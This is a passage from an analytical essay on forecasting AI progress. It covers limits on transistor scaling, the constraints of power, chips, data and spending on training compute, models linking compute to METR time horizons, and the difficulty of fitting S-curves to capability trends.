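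| Early 2000s | Leakage will exceed switching power by the late 2000s | It did not. Voltages levelled off, and new transistor shapes cut leakage |
| 2010 | Gates cannot be shorter than about 3 nm | Untested. Gates in production are still several times longer |
| 2022 | Shrinking will slow and saturate around 2028 | Open |

The leakage forecast failed largely because engineers replaced the flat transistor with the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around a thin upright fin and controls the current from three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with 80 billion transistors, as many as the H100 has, would lose 520 watts to leakage with the older transistors even when none were switching, compared with about 0.01 watts with FinFETs.

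These cases suggest judging a predicted limit by whether it comes from a design choice or from physics. Silicon dioxide and the flat transistor were choices of material and shape, and engineers found better ones. The minimum of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current comes from the physics of heat and applies to every conventional transistor. A FinFET gets closer to that minimum than a flat transistor did but cannot go below it, so it nearly eliminated leakage without bringing back Dennard scaling.

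Predicting which substitute will work is harder than predicting that one will. Moore wrote in 1975 that electron beams and X-rays would probably provide the fine resolution that later chips needed. Manufacturers instead kept using light, at shorter and shorter wavelengths, and now print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet.

An economic limit may already have ended Moore's law in its original form. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports that the transistor density of the best available chips was still growing exponentially, but that the density at which transistors were cheapest had stagnated more than a decade earlier. The second measure is closer to what Moore plotted in 1965. People who say Moore's law is alive and people who say it died around 2012 may be using different measures.

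### AI chips since 2023

For AI developers, price-performance matters more than density. Epoch AI estimated price-performance for all the major AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the 49% figure.

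Price-performance grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to the H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. A forecaster who fitted a line to the first six quarters would have reported a plateau just before better chips went on sale.

The trend is slower over a longer period. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026) puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years, or 32% a year. The faster estimate for 2023 to 2025 might reflect a real acceleration, but it might also reflect a single large jump near the end of those three years. It depends on which chips people bought as well as which were available. The estimate also uses what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturers as the price of their chips, which makes those chips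 look cheap compared with Nvidia's.

The figures for energy efficiency are less consistent. The same overview gives an improvement of about 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but 40% a year means doubling in about 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years means about 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) had given a doubling time of two years. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is roughly 32% a year, between the overview's two rates.

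### Where the gains came from

Smaller transistors explain only part of this progress. Designers also gave AI chips tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply matrices, and let them calculate with numbers that use fewer bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and most neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors well.

Epoch AI found that tensor cores are on average about 6 times as fast with a 19-bit format as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. Most of the sixfold gain must come from the specialised circuits, because 19 bits are not much shorter than 32. Together, tensor cores and shorter formats account for about half of the improvement in performance since they appeared. Epoch AI estimates that, excluding these two sources, the number of operations per second rose by only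 about 20% a year.

Designers can speed up chips by using shorter number formats, but only a few times. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about 8 times as fast, or 23% faster each year if spread over ten years. Epoch AI judges in its overview that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. Forecasts based on unadjusted operations per second depend on these gains, but the 49% trend in price-performance does not, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format.

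Larger packages are the most recent substitute. The H100 is one piece of silicon with 80 billion transistors, and its area is close to the largest a lithography machine can print at once. For the B200, Nvidia joined two pieces of about that size in one package, with 208 billion transistors in total, and made them with a similar manufacturing process. In 16-bit tensor arithmetic, the B200 is about 2.2 times as fast as the H100. The second piece of silicon accounts for a doubling, so all other changes added only about 10%. The B200 also draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast per watt.

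A larger package does not make each transistor cheaper, but buyers of Blackwell chips still got more performance per dollar. In late 2025, Epoch AI's price-performance figure for the GB200 was 1.76 times its figure for the H100, which uses the same generation of silicon. Nvidia's prices are well above its production costs, so price-performance can improve when its margins fall, even if manufacturing does not change.

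### Forecasting the limit for GPUs

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to forecast when progress in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI, would end. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of cores and the process size (their proxy for transistor size) explained 95% of the variation in performance. They then extended the trends in both features until each reached a limit.

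In their model, transistors stop shrinking at an uncertain size of at least 0.7 nanometres, not much more than the width of a silicon atom. Designers can then still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until they reach about 600,000 per core, near the lowest number in any GPU in the data. Across 1,000 runs with different values for these limits, the median date was about 2030 for reaching the size limit and 2033 for reaching the limit on transistors per core. Performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

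Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years and that software could use far more cores. They left out tensor cores and three-dimensional stacking of chips, and did not model heat separately. Their use of process size is questionable, since it is now mostly a name rather than a measurement. They defended it by showing that it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors.

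The predicted period has not begun as of late 2026, so nobody can score the date yet. AMD's MI300X has already exceeded the low end of the predicted performance ceiling, reaching 1.6 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second in 2023. Progress on this measure has otherwise been slow. In Epoch AI's data, which run to 2025, the highest 32-bit figure belongs to a chip that the Chinese company Biren announced in August 2022. Nvidia's leading chips improved by about 20%, from 6.7 × 10¹³ in 2022 to 8 × 10¹³ in 2025, while their 16-bit tensor performance grew by a factor of 2.5.

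Ordinary 32-bit performance seems to have stalled because AI developers rarely need it and designers used the silicon for tensor cores instead. If it is still flat in 2030, the forecast will appear correct, but that will be weak evidence that transistors have reached the size of atoms. The forecast would have been easier to test if it had covered the arithmetic that AI developers use.

### How efficient can a chip become?

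Energy efficiency has a limit that does not depend on how designers divide up the silicon. Ho and colleagues estimated it for CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, by adding up the two main uses of energy in a calculation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²).

The estimate divides a chip's energy use into the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them. It gives each quantity a range from optimistic to pessimistic and draws random combinations. The wire energy is harder to reduce, because the wires' capacitance per unit length has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and shortening them requires smaller transistors. The wire energy is also proportional to the square of the voltage, but lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5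 volts would only halve it.

The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. Under that assumption, the limit is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

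If efficiency grows 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach the limit of 207 times the H100's level in about 16 years, around 2038. If it doubles every 2.7 years, it would take about 21 years, until around 2043. The wider range runs from the early 2030s to about 2050. Progress would probably slow before reaching the limit. The estimate excludes optical connections, computing inside memory and reversible circuits that recover most of their energy, so any of these could extend the trend.

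### Forecasting a sum of trends

Chip performance is roughly a product of several factors, such as transistors per area, clock speed, area per package and useful operations per transistor. On a logarithmic scale a product becomes a sum, so the growth rate of the total is the sum of the growth rates of its parts:

g = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

When one source of growth stops, the overall growth rate falls by that source's contribution unless another source speeds up or a new one appears. More cores made up for much of the lost growth in clock speed, at least for parallel programs. Nothing fully replaced falling voltages, and energy efficiency has improved more slowly since.

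Forecasters can therefore make two opposite errors. Intel and the roadmap extrapolated a single part, clock speed, which depended on lowering voltage and had no substitute for it. Those who expected the gate oxide to end Moore's law mistook a limit on one part for a limit on the total. Moore's 1975 method avoids both errors by estimating how much each part has contributed and how much further it can improve. But it tends to predict slowdowns too early, because forecasters can't list substitutes that engineers have not yet invented. Extrapolating only the total has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that a substitute will always arrive in time.

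The size of a possible slowdown is easier to estimate than its date. Suppose chip speed has grown 60% a year, with shorter number formats contributing 23% a year, as in the example above. Once designers can't shorten the formats any further, growth falls to 30% a year (1.60 / 1.23 ≈ 1.30), and the doubling time rises from about 18 months to 32. To stay on the old trend, they would need another eightfold gain every ten years from larger packages, stacked chips or something not yet in use.

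## Predicting a slowdown from limits on compute

Developers have multiplied their training compute mainly by buying more chips, and partly by buying better ones. Forecasters can therefore split the growth in training compute into parts and ask how long each part can continue, as Moore did for the number of components on a chip.

### Splitting the growth into parts

The compute used in a training run is

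C = S · P · T · u,

where S is the cost of the hardware, P is its price-performance, T is the length of the run and u is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer actually uses. Since these quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) puts growth in training compute at about 4x a year and notes that training runs have become about 20% longer each year since 2010. If price-performance improves 1.39x a year, another Epoch AI estimate, the rest of the growth is 4 / (1.2 × 1.39), or 2.4x a year. Nearly all of that has to come from higher spending, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

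| Part | Growth per year | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | about 2.4x | Investors decline to risk larger sums |
| Price-performance | about 1.39x | Limits of chip design and manufacturing |
| Length of runs | about 1.2x | Methods improve so fast that a very long run is out of date when it ends |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost two thirds of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks training runs are unlikely to exceed a year. If run length grew 20% a year from 100 days, it would reach a year in about seven years. If spending and run length both stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, doubling about every two years instead of every six months.

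Besides money, a training run needs electricity, chips, data, and enough time for its steps to run one after another. For each of these inputs, a forecaster estimates the largest run that the supply in a given year would allow. The lowest of these estimates is the forecast for that year, and the input that sets it is the binding constraint.

### Two early forecasts

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (about 11.5x a year). Within two months, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) examined how soon such runs would become unaffordable.

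In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated when the trend would exceed the supply of chips. They found that a single model on the trend, if finished at the end of 2025, would have needed every GPU in every data centre for the previous three years. CSET listed cost and the limited supply of chips among the reasons to expect a slowdown, which it thought might already have begun.

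Training compute had fallen behind OpenAI's trend by about 2021, according to the online post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. The post estimated that staying on the trend would by then have taken about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That much compute would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* estimates that training compute doubled about every six months over the whole deep learning era.

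Later models fit the slower rate. According to *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, and training the leading models of 2024 took possibly 3 × 10²⁶. That 15-fold increase in two years is close to the 16-fold increase that comes from doubling every six months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have given an increase of about 130-fold.

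Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last. But a calculation like theirs gives only the latest date by which growth must slow. Growth actually slowed years earlier, to a still very fast 4x a year. Compute kept driving AI progress, contrary to what some readers might have concluded from their report.

### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030, which would mean a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which itself used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

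Epoch AI estimated the power required by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run required 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would require about 200 times as much power as the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

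Epoch AI estimated that American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW and could reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have 8 GW. This is only slightly more than the 6 GW required, and the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

| Constraint in 2030 | Supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
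|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply limit | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data range is so wide because compute rises with the square of the data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (pieces of words) takes about 6 · N · D operations. A common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of compute is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so N is D/20 and

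C ≈ 0.3 · D².

With 400 trillion tokens, this gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's lower figure. Fifty times as much data allows 2,500 times as much compute.

Nesov argues that the data will run out sooner. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They need less compute to reach a given quality but more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 400 trillion tokens are enough for only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, a twelfth of what the 20-token rule allows. Developers can repeat their data about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit. Nesov calculates that a sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or a 100-trillion-token dataset repeated 14 times. According to The Living Library, Stanford's AI Index cites projections that high-quality human text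 could run out between 2026 and 2032. Video and synthetic data could extend the supply, but nobody knows how well they replace text.

Latency limits the size of a training run even when chips are plentiful. Training consists of many steps, and in each one a batch of data passes through the model's layers in order. Developers can use larger batches to reduce the number of steps, but above a critical size the extra data in each batch helps less and less. A larger model also has more sequential operations per step. At some scale, the steps take longer than the months available for training.

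Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible by 2030. Power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips, though the estimated ranges overlap too much to make that order certain. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (November 2024) identified another limit, the time chips need to move data. With existing methods, this would become a problem beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 run, and developers could reach that size about three years after the paper's publication. Much larger batches might remove this limit.

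### Longer lead times

A training run can be physically feasible by 2030 and still happen later. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that while returns are uncertain, investors will commit hundreds of billions of dollars only in stages, waiting for each stage to produce results. The stages take longer as they grow, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the project may also need its own power plant, and the lead time rises to two or three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI summarises this as about one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in scale.

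OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute at the time, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects the cluster around 2035.

The delay reaches five years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because delays accumulate. Suppose OpenAI invests in rounds, each 2.2 times as large as the last, and each round originally took a year. Growth of 2.2x is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so every round takes about four months longer than the one before. The first round adds four months of delay, the second eight, the third twelve, and so on, for a total of about five years after five rounds.

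Epoch AI's main estimate of the delay per tenfold increase is a year, but this is rough, and its caveats contrast a possible four months with a figure of eight. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is typical. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs might still grow 5x a year for another one to two years if companies devoted a larger share of their chips to training.

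### If spending stops growing after 2028

Nesov's argument for a slowdown depends more directly on money. He estimates that the chips, buildings and supporting equipment for a frontier training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that rate of growth, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

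Nesov expects compute growth to drop from 3.55x a year to 1.4x a year, the rate at which price-performance improves, once spending stops growing. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050.

Readers of the post objected that 1.4x a year was too pessimistic, because chip designers such as Nvidia have large profit margins that would shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that margins can fall only once, so even removing 60% of a system's cost would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. Another reader expected 1.56x a year, combining 1.3x growth in chip production with 1.2x growth in chip performance. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

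Another reply pointed out that AI progress lags behind compute, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and can keep finding better methods for a while with the chips they have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, this commenter expected a visible slowdown in progress only around 2031 or 2032. Continued rapid progress in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

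### The inputs in late 2026

Spending has not yet slowed. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, while the lead-time forecast had assumed 2.2x for OpenAI. But two more years at 4x would bring Anthropic's spending to about $640 billion a year, so Nesov's question about money remains even if his date proves slightly early.

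Data centres have kept pace, with the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Chip supply is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

In 2024, Epoch AI named high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the main constraints on chip production. AI chips need this memory to work, so the continued growth in chip sales suggests that the limited supply of memory has not stopped the expansion, though it may have slowed it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

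The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a time by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew 4x a year and the total grew 2.5x, their share would rise 1.6-fold each year, going from 25% to 100% in about three years. From around 2028, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total. In practice the limit would come sooner, because Google, Meta and others also want chips.

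The power capacity of AI data centres has grown much faster than Epoch AI's central projection. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* cites the 2026 AI Index for a capacity of 29.6 GW, nearly the 30 GW that Epoch AI had projected for 2030. Epoch AI's figure was for the United States, while the newer one appears to be worldwide. But even if only half of the newer figure were American, that would be about 15 GW, well above the 6 to 10 GW on Epoch AI's central path for the end of 2025 and 2026.

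Public opposition could come to limit compute more than generating capacity does. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

The study in Constantin's title is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the main conclusions of the November 2026 edition. The panel credits scaling with the biggest advances in generative AI over the past five years but finds that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. As a result, developers are shifting towards reasoning and inference-time compute (compute that a model uses while answering). Constantin adds that the panel expects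 the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models, and describes AI as "not yet paying its way".

These conclusions match those of Epoch AI and Nesov on the constraints, but they include no date or growth rate that anyone could later check. The panel also does not predict that capabilities will stall. It notes that few people foresaw the past five years of progress and that, at the current pace, the next five should be just as surprising.

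### From compute to time horizons

A forecast of compute becomes a forecast of capability only with a model that connects the two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived such a model for METR's time horizon. It has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A measures the quality of algorithms, and doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. E is the compute that developers use for experiments. λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

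Let g stand for the growth rate of a quantity's logarithm. The first equation then gives

g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A),

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A · C rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Algorithmic progress therefore speeds up when E^λ grows faster than A^β and slows down when E^λ grows more slowly, so g_A settles at the rate where both grow equally fast, g_A = (λ/β) · g_E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that g_A takes only months to settle at current growth rates.

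Finally, suppose that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute R. Then C and E both grow at the rate g_R, and

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_R.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was also constant. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, halving g_R, the doubling time of the horizon would rise from 207 to 414 days. With Nesov's drop from 3.55x to 1.4x, it would rise to more than two years.

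The result depends on several assumptions:

- γ stays constant after 2025, so returns to compute do not diminish at larger scales.
- Research labour is not a bottleneck, whether people or AI systems supply it. This rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software.
- Training and experiments keep the same shares of compute.
- Algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth without much delay.

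Whitfill and colleagues tested the first assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers trained the different-sized models in each family with nearly the same methods, so A is almost constant within a family. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too little data for their size. Most of the time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

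The two straight trends alone cannot show that compute caused the growth in time horizons, for the same reason that past costs can hardly distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. METR has found that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster compute growth, which would be surprising if growth in time horizons were strictly proportional to growth in compute over short periods.

### A seven-year delay

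To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which the technology publication *The Information* reported in September 2025. The projection implies that compute growth will continue at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slow. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate.

Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it 7 years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer because 80% horizons are two to two and a half doublings shorter than 50% horizons, and those extra doublings would all happen while growth is slow.

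Whitfill and colleagues' results depend much more on the shape of the curve at large scales than on the number of human researchers. When they included human researchers and let their number keep growing, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let γ decline, as the data weakly suggested, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from 2 years to 7. The evidence for the curve's shape comes from only two families of models.

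The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR researcher, projects that models will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability by the end of 2029 if METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 continues, or by the end of 2027 if the four-month doubling time since 2024 does. On the faster trend, requiring 80% reliability adds only a few months. If that trend holds, models will reach one-month tasks before or just as OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and most of the seven-year delay will disappear.

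### Reinforcement learning and thinking for longer

Developers have recently found two uses for compute besides training on text. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and they let models reason longer before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that gains from both will be costly to sustain.

His argument about reinforcement learning starts from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. In these charts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning at answer time. A gain that takes 100 times as much reasoning would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started from very small amounts. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as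 the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes total training compute more than five times as large.

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but pays for reasoning each time someone asks a question. Solving a problem with 100 times as much reasoning costs about 100 times as much.

Epoch AI's hardware figures partly counter the point about reasoning. Capacity for running AI agents has grown much faster than raw computing power, so the same amount of reasoning is becoming easier to supply. But if demand for tokens is growing even faster, as Epoch AI estimates, long reasoning will remain expensive. Cheaper reasoning also would not improve the poor returns Ord sees in reinforcement learning.

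Nesov raises a separate doubt, that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. He cites a study that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was correct. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had few attempts, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. If this held generally, the original model's abilities would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve. The evidence dates from early 2025 and covers fairly small amounts of reinforcement learning. METR's finding of continued exponential improvement in November 2026 makes a low limit less likely, at least for tasks whose results are easy to check.

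### Could AI research replace compute growth?

The most important objection to all these forecasts is that AI systems may take over AI research. This would give developers far more research labour, and better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that AI systems able to handle the entire development cycle would start a runaway loop in which each generation quickly builds a better one.

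The loop makes progress accelerate without more hardware only if a number called r is greater than 1. *The AI explosion might never happen* defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that hardware is fixed and AI systems do all the research, so that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.4 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the last, so it takes twice as long.

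Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers makes it possible to estimate the effect. In that version, algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments:

g_A = (λ/β) · ((1 − α) · g_E + α · g_L),

where g_L is the growth of research labour and α is its weight. They use λ/β ≈ 0.95 and α ≈ 0.67, based on estimates for OpenAI. If only labour can grow, r is the product of the two, or about 0.64. The loop would then fall short of sustaining itself, but it would still amplify the progress that comes from growing compute.

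In Nesov's scenario, compute growth drops from 3.55x to 1.4x a year. If humans do the research and their number keeps growing 1.6x a year, as OpenAI's staff has, the formula gives time-horizon growth at 38% of its previous rate. If AI systems do all the research, and their number rises with both compute and software efficiency, time-horizon growth settles at 62% of its previous rate. Full automation would thus make up for a large part of the lost growth in compute. Developers would probably also get a temporary burst of progress when automation began, which these long-run rates leave out.

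The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than that. In a September 2026 essay, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to r, then r is now 0.1 to 0.2. A loop that weak would increase algorithmic progress by about 11% to 25%, far too little to make up for a sharp slowdown in compute.

Naam also shows how much help current systems still need. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, with similar results in July. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at the same rate on three-hour tasks. Anthropic reported that its models collaborated on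 or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none of them fully on their own.

Models may be improving even if their success rate on OpenAI's tasks is flat, because researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as models improve. Today's need for supervision also provides little evidence about r, which describes what happens once supervision is no longer necessary. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

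Ord concludes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth heading towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but that some feedback loops produce faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. He also stresses how long each cycle of a loop takes. If each generation of AI requires a training run of several months, even a strong loop can't complete a cycle faster than that.

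The disagreement is largely about whether research labour can replace experiments. The formula above assumes it can, since enough additional labour makes up for any shortage of compute. If researchers instead need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, millions of AI researchers would mostly wait for chips, and Whitfill and colleagues' simpler model, with compute as the only input, would be more accurate. Developers could test this by giving some research teams much less compute than others and comparing how quickly their algorithms improve.

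## Fitting S-curves and guessing how long a trend will last

Limits on chips, power and money give forecasters a reason to expect a slowdown and a rough date for it. Some analysts instead look for signs of a slowdown in the capability data by fitting an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and later levels off at a ceiling. They use the fitted curve to estimate where growth will stop. Others doubt that anyone understands the causes of AI progress well enough to predict a slowdown, so they guess how long the trend will last from how long it has already lasted.

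### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic. It describes a quantity y that grows at the rate

y′ = k · y · (1 − y/L),

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y approaches L, the term shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is

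y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point, at which y is half of L. If E is the value that y would have reached had growth stayed exponential, the same curve is

y = E / (1 + E/L).

| Pure exponential (E) | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

In the first row, a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the value by about 10%. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was far wider, from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. The curve with a ceiling of 100 falls to half the exponential only in the second row, at its inflection point.

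Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) examine this problem in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve). Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but little information about the ceiling, and after the inflection point the reverse is true. Some S-curves are even harder to forecast than the logistic. If growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then slows, no measurement before that point can reveal the ceiling, however precise.

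Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate growth. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, notes that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Estimated ceilings tend to be about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues pass on a suggestion by Theodore Modis, who studies S-curves, to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling.

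The predicted ceiling also depends on which S-curve is fitted. Technology forecasters most often use the logistic and Gompertz curves, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at 50% of its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at 37%. If a series is at its inflection point today, the logistic therefore puts the ceiling at 2 times the current level and the Gompertz at 2.7 times. More data would show which curve fits better, but *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that by the time the fit is reliable, most of the development has already happened.

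### An S-curve for METR's time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

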